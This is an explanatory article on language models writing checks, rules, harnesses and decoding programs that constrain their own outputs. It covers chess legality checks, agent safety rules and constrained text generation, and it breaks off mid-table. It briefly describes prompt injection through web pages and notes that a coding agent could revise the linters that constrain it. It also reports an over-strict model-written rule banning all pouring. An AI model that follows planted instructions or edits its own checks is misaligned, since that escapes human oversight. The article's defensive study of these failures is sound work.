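# Using language models to write code and checks that constrain their own outputs

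## What it means for a model to write its own constraints

A language model can write code that limits what it does afterwards. In chess, for example, the model can write a function before play begins called `is_legal_action`, which takes a board and a proposed move and returns true or false. During the game, the model proposes a move and ordinary software runs the function on it. If the result is false, the software discards the move and asks the model for another. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in one chess competition.

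A self-written constraint is code, a rule, a test or a proof that a language model writes and that then limits the outputs or actions of that model or another model in the same system. The chess function is one example.

The easiest way to constrain a model is to put the rule in the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions, but then nothing outside the model enforces it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 systems in commercial or public use and found that 14 let users write policies. These policies are usually in ordinary language, so they work only if the model complies. The researchers compare this to asking for a promise to behave.

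A programmer can also write the filter by hand. This is probably the better choice for chess, which has well-tested libraries, but a programmer has to write another filter for every new game, website or company policy.

Another option is to have a second model judge each proposed action. The judge can weigh circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw, but it is open to the same manipulation as the model it monitors. Wang and colleagues compare a rule that permits reading files only inside a project folder with a judge that must decide whether reading the system's password file is relevant to fixing a web application. Software can check the rule exactly, but the judge has to guess at facts about the user's situation, and hostile text can influence that guess.

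In the strict sense, a model writes its own constraint when it both writes the constraint and works under it. In the chess example, Gemini-2.5-Flash did this by writing the check and then proposing the moves. In the looser sense, the constraint comes from a different model, or from the same model in a separate call with different instructions and context. A model that misunderstands castling may propose an illegal castling move and also write a check that accepts it. The same problem arises when a model writes both a program and its tests. A check from a different model or a separate call may not contain the same mistake, but it could.

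### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

Many of the constraints in use apply to agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments, for example `send_payment("Bob", 100)`. The model produces only the text of the request. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and can refuse them. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also counts memory, permission boundaries and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) as parts of the harness.

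A constraint on an agent usually sits between the request and its execution. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such constraints as rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the harness pauses and asks the user before the agent transfers money to someone who is not a family member.

Many of these rules guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in data a model reads so that the model will follow them. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for the agent to forward the user's email. Researchers measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

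### Four questions for every constraint

Self-written constraints differ a good deal from one another, and four questions bring out most of the differences:

1. What source does the model derive the constraint from?
2. When does the constraint become fixed, and who can change it afterwards?
3. What enforces it?
4. How does anyone check that it is right?

The source of a constraint may be a rulebook, a company policy, a user's request or a record of past failures. The source limits how good the constraint can be, because a model working from a vague policy has to guess what the policy leaves out.

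It is easier to overlook when a constraint is written and who can change it later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose product has about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, the company's coding agent. The team allows each part of the program to depend only on certain other parts. Codex also wrote the linters that enforce this rule, which are programs that search source code for forbidden patterns. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns it into code. But Codex also writes every later change to the repository, and human review is optional, so the agent can in principle revise the linters that constrain it.

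In *Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, an agent revises its own harness. It looks for patterns in its failures and proposes small edits, which take effect only after regression tests that rerun earlier tasks to check that nothing has broken. The final harnesses raised pass rates in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, including on tasks the agent had not used for the edits. In a loop like this, the lasting constraints are the parts the agent cannot edit, presumably the tests and the rule for accepting a change.

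The enforcer is the component that applies a constraint at run time, and it is either ordinary code or another model call. A single rule can involve both. AgentSpec evaluates a rule's conditions in code, but one of its possible responses sends the problem back to the language model to reconsider, so the outcome then depends on a model's judgement again.

People can check the constraint by reading it, testing it on examples or proving something about it. These methods differ greatly in what they can establish.

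### Why code can be more dependable than its author

The main reason to trust a model's code more than the model itself is that a rule often has to hold over many calls. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 1% of calls, independently each time. The probability of at least one breach in *n* calls is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 calls and over 99% for 500. A correct function that enforces the same rule prevents every breach, however many calls there are. The model has to get the rule right only once, when it writes the function, and the function can be examined before anything depends on it.

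A faulty function fails the same way every time an input triggers the fault. If the chess function omits en passant, an unusual pawn capture, it will reject every such capture in every game. Averaged over all positions, it could err as often as the model would have. But its errors are repeatable, so a tester can reproduce one and a programmer can fix it permanently, though an attacker who finds it first can exploit it until then. The 63% figure also assumes that the model's errors are independent, when they probably cluster on difficult or hostile inputs, so it is an illustration of how small error rates accumulate, not a forecast.

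Code also gives the same output each time it receives the same input, provided it does not consult a clock, a random number or another model. Language models do not reliably do this, partly because they normally choose each word with some randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services can vary their answers even with the randomness turned off. Part of the cause is rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a response can change with the number or version of the graphics processors, or with how many requests they handle together. Small early differences can then grow into different chains of reasoning. A judge model may therefore block an action once and allow the same action later.

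Running a check also takes little time. In AgentSpec, evaluating a rule's conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, compared with 25.4 seconds for the agent's whole run.

When a check takes little compute and can be repeated, a model can retry after a failed output. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) formalizes this retry loop. A generator produces an output, and a guard function returns a verdict and feedback. If the verdict is negative, the workflow does not advance, the feedback is added to the model's input, and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, all *R* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴿ. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time fails all three of its attempts in 0.8% of cases. Thompson tested the loop on three programming tasks with 13 small models. Among the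 models able to follow the instructions, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1 times the compute.

All of this assumes that the guard is correct. Suppose it accepts every legal move and 5% of illegal ones, and the model proposes an illegal move one time in five. Even with unlimited retries, the model plays an illegal move about 1.2% of the time (0.01 illegal out of 0.81 accepted).

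### Wrong permissions and wrong refusals

A constraint can give a wrong permission, which lets through something it should stop, or a wrong refusal, which stops something legitimate. An evaluation needs to count both, because either one alone is easy to eliminate. A function that always returns false never gives a wrong permission, but it makes the agent useless by blocking everything.

AgentSpec gives examples of one rule that is too loose and one that is too strict. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for a simulated household robot. One guideline was that the robot should not put things that cannot be heated on a stove burner, but o1's rule allowed a kettle full of wine. Another was that the robot should not pour liquids when the result would be unsafe, but o1's rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

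These mistakes have different causes. The stove guideline was reasonably clear, but the code did not implement it correctly. The pouring guideline was vague, and a total ban is one fair reading of it, so better programming would not have fixed the problem. A specification is an exact statement of what a program or rule must do, which people or software can check it against. The pouring mistake is a specification gap, a difference between what people meant and what is written in the formal rule or specification.

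o1's rules caught 95.56% of the dangerous household tasks and 87.26% of the risky programs in cases it had not seen. Some risky programs got through because o1 had listed only the sensitive files in its examples and overlooked similar ones. In driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The paper also reports a "recall" of 70.96% for the household rules and attributes it to missed dangers. This seems inconsistent with the 95.56%, so the individual failures are probably a better guide than the recall figure. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand stopped every hazardous household task but also wrongly refused some safe ones, which slightly lowered the robot's completion rate on safe tasks, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

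Different checks find different faults. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and can reveal an error, but it doesn't show what happens on inputs nobody tried. A static check, such as the OpenAI linters, examines code or a rule without running it. It is quick and covers the whole text, but it finds only the patterns its author thought to look for. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input covered. For a payment rule, the specification might be that for every request *x*, if `allow(x)` is true, then the amount in *x* is at most $500. A thousand successful tests would make this likely, and a proof would establish it for every possible request. The proof would not show whether $500 was the right limit, or whether an agent could get around it by making two payments of $400.

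### Reasoning, retrieval and execution

When a model answers a question unaided, it works out which steps to take, retrieves the facts or values those steps need, and executes the steps. Self-written constraints grew out of attempts to move execution out of the model. In 2022, three papers did this by having models write programs.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, had a model solve word problems by writing short Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. It compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its steps in prose and does the arithmetic itself. Both methods used an earlier OpenAI model also called Codex. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting solved 65.6% and programs solved 72.0%. When the researchers replaced a number in each question with a random one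 of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought prompting fell to about 23% and programs to about 61%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose steps were nearly the same for the small and large numbers, which suggests that arithmetic was the main weakness.

Their own opening example contains an error that an interpreter would not fix. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and a shop returns 6. The model, reasoning in prose, calculated the loaves left as 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The subtraction is correct, but the returned loaves should have been added, which gives 74. A program with the same wrong sign would also have produced 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that an interpreter executes a wrong program as written, so a mistake in formulating the problem goes unchecked.

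Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) worked on the same idea at the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They observed that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 right in a row. Having an interpreter do the computation raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average across their datasets. Of 198 failures that remained on questions about financial tables and text, 47% came from fetching the wrong values, 33% from faulty logic and 15% from both. In the other 5%, the researchers thought the model's answer was correct. Retrieval was now the largest source of error, and a constraint that reads a policy or a database can also retrieve the wrong information.

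*Code as Policies* (2022), a robotics paper from Google by Liang, Huang and colleagues, used a model to turn natural-language commands into robot code. Given a command to move right until the robot saw an apple, the model wrote a loop that kept the robot moving until an object detector found one. Such a program separates control flow (which operations run and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass through them). The camera image determines when the loop ends, but it cannot add an operation to the program. Later systems use this separation by fixing a program before an agent reads any untrusted data.

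Researchers also had to restrict what a model's code could do on a real machine. Liang and colleagues used a static check to reject any program that imported other software, used certain special variables or called the Python functions that run text as code. Chen and colleagues blocked imports because a generated program might delete files, though they acknowledged that this could cause problems on other tasks. In both projects, people wrote the limits on the model's programs. Agents began writing such checks themselves more recently, and in 2026 Fu and colleagues still described the code that agents create for themselves during a task, including tests and temporary tools, as relatively underexplored.

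## Code that stops a model from making illegal moves in games

Games are convenient for studying constraints that a model writes for itself, because their rules are exact and the game software reports every illegal move. Illegal moves caused most of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in the chess competition mentioned earlier. In March 2026, Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this model write code to catch its own illegal moves in 145 games.

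The games come from TextArena, a collection of text-based games that includes chess, checkers, Sudoku and blackjack. Many are variants of one another, including nine versions of the number puzzle 2048 and 13 of a dice game called Pig. The team left out nine games whose moves are free conversation. Some of the remaining games print a list of available moves each turn, and the team deleted these lists so that the code couldn't copy them. The model had to work out the legal moves from a description of the game and from feedback on its mistakes.

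### Two functions and a rule for repairing them

For each game, Flash writes two Python functions. `propose_action(board)` takes the text of the board and returns a random move that is supposed to be legal. `is_legal_action(board, action)` takes the board and a move and returns true or false. The chess code includes helper functions that find the king and check whether an enemy piece attacks a given square, since a player may not leave the king under attack.

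During training, this code plays the game without the model. Ten copies of the game run in parallel for up to 1,000 steps each, and a run ends if the code crashes or makes an illegal move. A component called the critic combines up to five of the failed steps into a report, which Flash uses to revise the code.

If `is_legal_action` returned true for the illegal move, both it and `propose_action` were wrong, so Flash revises both. If it returned false, the check was right and Flash revises only `propose_action`.

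### Choosing which program to revise

A model that keeps revising a single program can get stuck on a bad approach, so the software keeps every version in a tree, where each new program branches off from the one it revises. At each step, the model can revise the best program so far or go back to one it has revised less often.

The software chooses which program to revise next by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose results are uncertain. For each program, it keeps a probability distribution over how likely another revision is to succeed. It draws one random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest number. Promising programs are chosen most often, but a program with few revisions has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen too. Each failed revision makes a program less likely to be chosen again.

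Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed this version of the method in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. Let *h* be a program's score between 0 and 1, which in the games is the share of its moves that were legal, and let *N* be the number of times the model has revised the program without success. The random number comes from a Beta distribution, a distribution over values between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 + *Ch* and 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*. The constant *C* sets how much the score counts. Lou and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the mean (1 + *h*)/(3 + *N*).

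Suppose 90% of one program's moves are legal and 40% of another's are, and Flash has not yet revised either program. Their means are 0.63 and 0.47, so the search is more likely to pick the better program. After two failed revisions, the better program's mean drops to 0.38, and the search becomes more likely to pick the other one. Tang and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, visual puzzles and software verification, where it typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than simpler strategies.

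Training ends when all the code's moves are legal or time runs out. For the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to test actual play, training took 14.5 iterations on average, and 19 of the games took fewer than ten. Chess took 64 and Othello 62, while the puzzles Lights Out and Peg Jump took one each.

### Filter, verifier and policy

One of the three ways the finished code can constrain the model is by acting as a filter. The code generates a set of legal moves, and the model ranks them. If the code misses a legal move, the model can't choose it, however good it is.

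When the code is used as a verifier, it checks each move the model chooses, as in the earlier chess example. If it rejects a move, the model is told that the move was illegal and asked for another. The model can consider any move, but if the code wrongly rejects a legal one, the model has to play something else.

When the code is used as a policy, it chooses the moves, and the model is not used once the game begins, much like the robot programs in *Code as Policies*. The experiments cover the verifier and the policy.

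Flash with the verifier played Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger model, in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. Flash with the verifier also won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without it.

Flash with the verifier scored an average reward of 0.745, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 16 one-player games with 20 matches each. Pro scored 0.707 and Flash alone scored 0.673. About two-thirds of the improvement over Flash alone came from two puzzles, Peg Jump and Rush Hour. Flash alone made the most illegal moves in these two games, at 32% and 18%, which suggests that the verifier helped by preventing illegal moves.

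Other changes in reward are harder to explain by the prevention of illegal moves. The reward rose by 0.11 in Lights Out, where Flash alone had made no illegal moves, and fell by 0.19 in Bandit, where it had made almost none. These changes are probably due to chance, so the small one-player lead over Pro is weaker evidence than the two-player result.

For the policy, the team changed the score that guides the search. A program scores zero if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the reward at the end of the game. This search was longer, averaging 89.4 iterations. The policies earned an average reward of 0.870 in the one-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

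GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the policy did better in three, and they tied in eight. The policy had a higher average score because it won by large margins in two puzzles, Peg Jump (1.000 against 0.429) and the Fifteen Puzzle (0.597 against 0.183). The team ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, so the policy's average lead of 0.026 doesn't show that it is the better player overall. Running GPT-5.2 at both settings cost about $640, while the policy cost almost nothing to run.

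Lou and colleagues did not try the policy on two-player games. They expect this to be much harder, because a good player usually has to search through the opponent's possible replies.

Working code can contain its author's assumptions, as Flash's policy for Minesweeper shows. The policy first works out which squares must be safe, and if there are none, it estimates the risk of each square. For squares with no numbers beside them, the estimate relies on the board having ten mines, a number Flash wrote into the code with a comment that it was a common setup. On a board with a different number of mines, the policy would guess badly, but a legality test would not reveal the mistake because every move would still be legal.

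### What the 100% figure establishes

After training, Lou and colleagues tested the code for each game in ten new runs of 1,000 steps. Every move was legal in all 145 games.

A test with no illegal moves doesn't rule out a small error rate. If each step independently has probability *p* of an illegal move, the probability of *n* steps without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 steps without an illegal move, one can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%, or one illegal move in 3,300 steps.

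But the steps are not independent, because each position develops from the one before it. In the worst case, each run counts as only one observation, and ten clean runs would show, at the same confidence, that fewer than about 26% of runs contain an illegal move. The right figure for most games is probably between these two. If finished games restart, as they did in training, it should be closer to 0.03% for very short games. For example, 1,000 steps of tic-tac-toe would then cover more than a hundred games.

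*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a similar bound for game code written by a model: ln(1/δ)/*n*, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The bound applies only to situations that arise as they did in the test. This limitation is more serious for the verifier, because the test moves came from the code, whereas in a real game the verifier judges moves that Flash proposes.

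The appendix to *AutoHarness* shows that Flash with the verifier still made illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games. Only 96.59% of its moves were legal in the Fifteen Puzzle, 97.24% in Rush Hour and 98.25% in Peg Jump. Averaged over the 16 games, the verifier raised the share of legal moves from 94.1% to 99.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the illegal moves, but the paper's abstract says that the harness prevents all of them. The policies, which play their own moves, did reach 100% in all 16 games.

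The gap may exist because training can stop once `propose_action` makes only legal moves, even if `is_legal_action` has had little testing. In chess, for example, training could finish with a `propose_action` that never castles, so `is_legal_action` might never be tested on castling. Six of the seven games with remaining illegal moves had finished training within five iterations. Alternatively, the harness may have let a move through after several refusals. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

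The legal-move rate also does not measure how often the verifier rejects legal moves, because it counts only moves that were played, and rejected moves are never played. Training does not correct these errors either, because only illegal moves and crashes lead to revisions. In principle, an `is_legal_action` that always returned false could remain unchanged through training, as long as `propose_action` proposed legal moves.

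Lou and colleagues did not report how often the checks wrongly rejected moves. Flash's results with the verifier make it unlikely that the checks rejected many good moves in the 32 games. But a chess check that rejected every en passant capture would hardly affect the win rate.

The team could easily have measured how often the code rejects legal moves in games like chess. The original chess text lists every legal move, including all 20 at the start, so they could have run `is_legal_action` on each one and counted the rejections. They had to hide these lists from the code during training but could have used them to test it afterwards.

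The function may be unable to avoid rejecting some legal moves if the information it receives is incomplete. In chess, castling is legal only if neither the king nor the rook has moved. If the text shows only the current position, a function can't always tell whether they have moved, so it must accept some illegal castling moves or reject some legal ones.

### Writing the whole game instead

A model can also write a program, called a code world model, that simulates the entire game. The program lists the legal moves in each position, works out the result of each move, and determines when the game ends and who has won. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote for ten games. Before each turn, a conventional search program simulated 1,000 continuations and chose the most promising move.

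This method tests legality more thoroughly than AutoHarness does. The model starts with the rules and records of five games, which list the legal moves at every step. Automatic tests compare the simulator with these records, so they can catch both legal moves that the simulator omits and illegal moves that it allows.

For the five games without hidden information, the simulators passed all these tests after an average of 2 to 17 model calls, depending on the game. They were also almost perfectly accurate on new positions. In nine of the ten games, the search program with a model-written simulator matched or beat Gemini-2.5-Pro choosing its own moves.

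Many of these wins came from forfeits, which happen when a player makes an illegal move or its program fails. Gemini forfeited 189 of 200 games in a chess variant that the researchers invented. It forfeited only three games of Connect Four but lost all 200, so planning ahead was also a large advantage.

The simulators were less reliable for some games with hidden information. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring in several stages, the simulator still failed many tests after 500 model calls. The player using this simulator beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. It forfeited 94% of its own games against a search program that had the true rules.

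Lou and colleagues consider a full simulator unnecessarily demanding for complex games where a fairly simple strategy works. Using one also gives up the model's own judgement about which legal move is best. But a legality check cannot plan ahead, and the Connect Four result shows how much planning can matter.

A simulator can also pass every test and still contain an error that makes the program using it win less often. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between skilled ones. A simulator without the rule matched every recorded random move, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the search program visited. But the program using it won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% for a program that also had the correct rules.

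If a rule comes up in a share *r* of random games, the probability that it comes up in none of *n* games is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games, that probability is 36% with 40 games and less than 1% with 200. For a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games, it is 98% with 200 games.

The OpenAI models in the study correctly implemented rules described in their instructions, but they did not infer the missing rule from additional examples, even ones chosen to show it.

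Testing on skilled play worked better than testing on random play. Aguilar Martín built another game and wrote a deliberately faulty function to estimate what a player could not see. The function passed a test of 2,000 random games, but a player using it lost every match. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent program exposed the fault. A similar test for the AutoHarness verifier would use the moves Flash proposes, including the legal ones.

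### When the environment does not report every mistake

AutoHarness works because the game identifies each illegal move immediately and correctly. Most software that agents use doesn't give this kind of feedback when they break a rule. An email program, for example, will send a confidential file to the wrong person without reporting an error. Two later studies show what happens when the feedback is weaker.

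In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to build complete harnesses for their own agent runs. Each model started with a minimal harness and a few example tasks, and later revised its work using the results of further tasks. These results show whether an agent succeeded but, unlike a game, do not identify the faulty step.

In writing and machine-learning experiments, the best model-built harnesses matched or exceeded human-built ones, but they were well behind in programming and online research. The harness that Claude Opus 4.8 built for itself solved 69.3% of the tasks in one programming benchmark, compared with 80.0% for the human-built harness. In a benchmark of difficult web searches, the scores were 52.4% and 92.2%, respectively.

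The later revisions helped less on tasks hidden during development. According to *HarnessDev*, Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on visible tasks but only 1.4 on hidden ones. The gains also depended on which model used the harness. GPT-5.5's revisions raised its own score on hidden tasks by 3.8 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 10.3. A harness may therefore need retesting whenever the model inside it changes.

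*Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that some of the mechanisms the models added could never run. A safety check with this fault would not stop anything, even though it would look fine to someone reading only that function.

In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied safety rules directly. Their system starts with limited evidence about a new kind of attack, such as a research paper or a few examples. One model summarises how the attack works. A second writes a safety specification, and a third invents test cases that include both attacks and tasks the agent can complete safely. A fourth revises the harness to meet the specification, without seeing the new test cases. A judge model then scores the results, and the process repeats for five rounds.

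The harness is a single Python file that contains both safety instructions for the agent and code that controls its actions, so code enforces only part of the constraint. In most of the experiments, one model wrote the harness and a different model worked under it.

On a benchmark of 2,000 agent tasks, the average attack success rate across four models was 51.4% without a defence. It fell to 35.8% when the system had only research papers to work from, and to 28.5% when it also had examples from the benchmark. To catch wrong refusals, Xiong and colleagues also measured how often agents completed legitimate tasks safely. This rate rose from 44.5% to 49.8% with papers alone and to 58.4% with both.

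The new test cases in each round were essential. On a sample of 300 tasks with one small model, the full system working from papers alone reduced attack success from 54.0% to 26.0%. Reusing the first round's cases throughout left it at 53.7%. Results varied widely on a second benchmark, where attacks consist of several tool calls that look harmless individually. For the same small model, attack success averaged 39.1% over three repeats, with a standard deviation of 27.1 points.

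In one case, a user asks an agent to raise the peak load of an electricity grid to 8,000 kilowatts, although the permitted range is 1,000 to 7,000. Unlike a game that rejects illegal moves, the tool that changes the load reports success even for a forbidden value, so a method that learned only from error messages would treat the action as correct. Under the HASTE harness, the agent first looks up the permitted range and then refuses the request.

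HASTE doesn't have reliable error messages, so it depends on the judge model to decide which actions were unsafe. Xiong and colleagues compared five safety judges on the 300 tasks and found that pairs agreed between 69% and 84% of the time. A harness developed with a different judge let more attacks succeed.

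## Programs that steer text generation under hard constraints

Checking finished outputs works for chess because a move is only a few characters long and the model's next attempt has a good chance of being legal. It works much less well when nearly every attempt fails, which can happen when a model is asked to write a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth word is "Glasgow", the eighth is "in" and the eleventh is "and". In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) gave 98 requests of this type to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and practically none of its sentences met the conditions. Only 3% of the sentences from OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

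The DisCIPL system constrains text while a model is writing it. For each request, a capable model called the planner writes a short program that controls how a smaller model, the follower, generates the answer.

### Masks and grammars

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to these probabilities. In constrained decoding, software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The software makes a list, called a mask, that marks each token with a one or a zero. It sets the probability of every token marked zero to zero, then picks from the rest. For example, after the third word of the Glasgow sentence, a mask could rule out everything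 except "Glasgow".

People usually write the rules behind the masks. In grammar prompting, an early alternative, the model writes them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this method on specialised computer languages in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*. In one example, the model must turn "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM" into a command for a calendar program. An expert has already written a grammar for the whole calendar language, listing the pieces a command can contain and how they fit together. The model first writes a much smaller grammar with only the rules this request needs: creating an event, Wednesday, 3PM, Jean, and a function that finds someone's manager. It then writes the command within that smaller grammar.

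A parser, which is software that analyses text according to a grammar, ensures that the model's commands follow the grammar. The model writes a complete command, and if the parser finds a mistake, it keeps the longest valid beginning and lists the pieces that could come next. The software adds the piece to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model continues from there.

The software also requires every rule in the small grammar to come from the expert's grammar, so the model can't permit a command with invalid syntax. But the model can leave out a rule that the request needs. If it omits the function that finds a manager, the correct command can't be written, which is a wrong refusal.

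Wang and colleagues tested the method with Codex, the OpenAI model from the 2022 experiments, on questions about US geography. Ordinary prompting gave the right result for 81.5% of questions. Writing a grammar first raised this to 87.5% without enforcement and 88.9% with it, so most of the benefit came from planning the command rather than from the constraint. Supplying the smallest grammar that could produce the correct command raised accuracy to 96.8%. That grammar reveals part of the answer, but the gap suggests that many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rules. Grammar prompting did not help with languages that the model had probably seen often in training, such as the database language SQL.

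Text that a grammar accepts as valid can still read badly. If a mask restricts the fourth word, for example, a model could write "The big brown Glasgow" and continue generating from there.

### How a DisCIPL program works

In the experiments, GPT-4o was the planner and Llama-3.2-1B was the follower, so the constraints are self-written in the looser sense. The planner receives the request, a tutorial on a programming library for controlling language models, and example programs for other types of task. It replies with a Python program whose two main parts are `step` and `check`.

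Each call to `step` adds a stretch of text. For the Glasgow sentence, the first call lets the follower write three words and then adds "Glasgow". The second call lets it write three more and adds "in", and the third lets it write two and adds "and". The last call has the follower write the remaining seven words, then applies a mask that limits the next token to a full stop, a question mark or an exclamation mark.

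Before each stretch, the program can add a hint to the follower's prompt, such as a list of the required words still to come. Ordinary code computes the hint, so the follower does not have to keep count. When the task is to write a shopping list on a budget, the program adds up the prices so far and puts the amount left in the prompt.

`check` takes the finished sentence and returns true or false. Here it splits the sentence into words, tests whether there are 18, and compares the fourth, eighth and eleventh with the required words.

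If the program crashes or runs for too long, the software sends the error message to the planner, which writes a corrected version, up to three times. The first retry fixed about half of the initial errors, and later ones fixed fewer. This loop responds only to errors that stop the program, so the planner gets no feedback if a program runs smoothly but breaks a constraint, for example by producing 19-word sentences.

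### Weights and resampling

Forcing "Glasgow" to be the fourth word can ruin the sentence. DisCIPL therefore has the follower write many candidate sentences in parallel, 32 in the sentence experiments. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. When the program forces a word, the software multiplies the candidate's weight by the probability the follower gave that word.

Suppose three candidates begin "The students at", "The year begins" and "The big brown". The follower might give "Glasgow" a probability of 0.20 after the first, 0.01 after the second and 0.001 after the third. These probabilities become the weights, which add up to 0.211, so the candidates' shares are 94.8%, 4.7% and 0.5%.

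The software then resamples by drawing three new candidates at random from the old ones, with these shares as the probabilities. The same candidate can be drawn more than once. On average, about 95% of the copies come from "The students at Glasgow", and there is an 85% chance that all three do. The copies start again with equal weights, and each continues differently. One might become "The students at Glasgow often meet friends in" and another "The students at Glasgow have long believed in".

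In general, if candidate *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the next step multiplies that weight by *uᵢ*, the new weight is *wᵢuᵢ* and the candidate's share of the total is *Wᵢ* = *wᵢuᵢ* / Σ*ⱼwⱼuⱼ*. Resampling when the weights are nearly equal would reduce variety without any benefit, so the software resamples only when the effective number of candidates, 1/Σ*Wᵢ*², falls below a threshold. Three equally weighted candidates have an effective number of 3, while the three in the example have an effective number of 1.1.

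Words that the follower chooses freely also affect the weights. The follower proposes words using a prompt that contains the request and the hints. The software then scores them using a general prompt, such as "Write a sentence that is grammatically correct and makes sense". If a word has probability *q* under the first prompt and *p* under the second, the software multiplies the weight by *p*/*q*. A word that is likely only because it appears in the request therefore lowers the candidate's weight.

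### Why forcing needs a correction

Without weights, masks change how often a model produces each valid text. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) has a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one of them must be 1. The valid results are 001, 010 and 100, and each should appear a third of the time because the model gives them equal probability.

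With masks, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, the other two must be 0, so 100 appears half the time. If it is 0, the second digit can be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 each appear a quarter of the time. The mask at the first digit does not reflect how many valid results can follow each choice.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies each result's weight, at every step, by the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens. For 100, that probability is 1 at the first digit and ½ at each of the others, so the weight is ¼. For 001 and 010, only the last digit is restricted, so the weight is ½. Multiplying each result's frequency by its weight gives ⅛ in all three cases, so they are equally likely again.

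A mask or a forced word also makes "Glasgow" as certain after "The year begins" as after "The students at". Only the weights show that the follower gave it a much lower probability after "The year begins". *GrammarRL* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by training the model with the masks in place and rewarding it for the quality of the complete text.

### Constraining during generation or checking afterwards

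Grand and colleagues compared three ways of using the candidates.

In rejection sampling, the follower writes complete sentences unconstrained, and the program keeps those that pass `check`. The AutoHarness verifier does much the same with chess moves. If one sentence in 1,000 is valid, 32 attempts have only a 3% chance of producing a valid one.

Importance sampling uses `step` to force the required words and multiplies the weights along the way, but it compares the candidates only once all of them are complete. It then picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Nearly every sentence is valid if the program is right, but the follower does as much work to finish a weak candidate like "The big brown Glasgow" as it does to finish a better one.

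Sequential Monte Carlo also uses `step`, but it resamples during generation, as in the example above. Without resampling, it would be the same as importance sampling (*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2025).

The main tests came from COLLIE, a benchmark of writing tasks with exact conditions. Grand and colleagues added four puzzles of their own: a poem of eight lines with eight words each, a grant abstract that avoids certain words, a list of ingredients costing less than $18, and a travel itinerary. In the table, the first number is the share of valid answers and the second is GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating on a ten-point scale.

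| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.04 / 9.0 | 0.60 / 7.8 | 0.08 / 8.7 |
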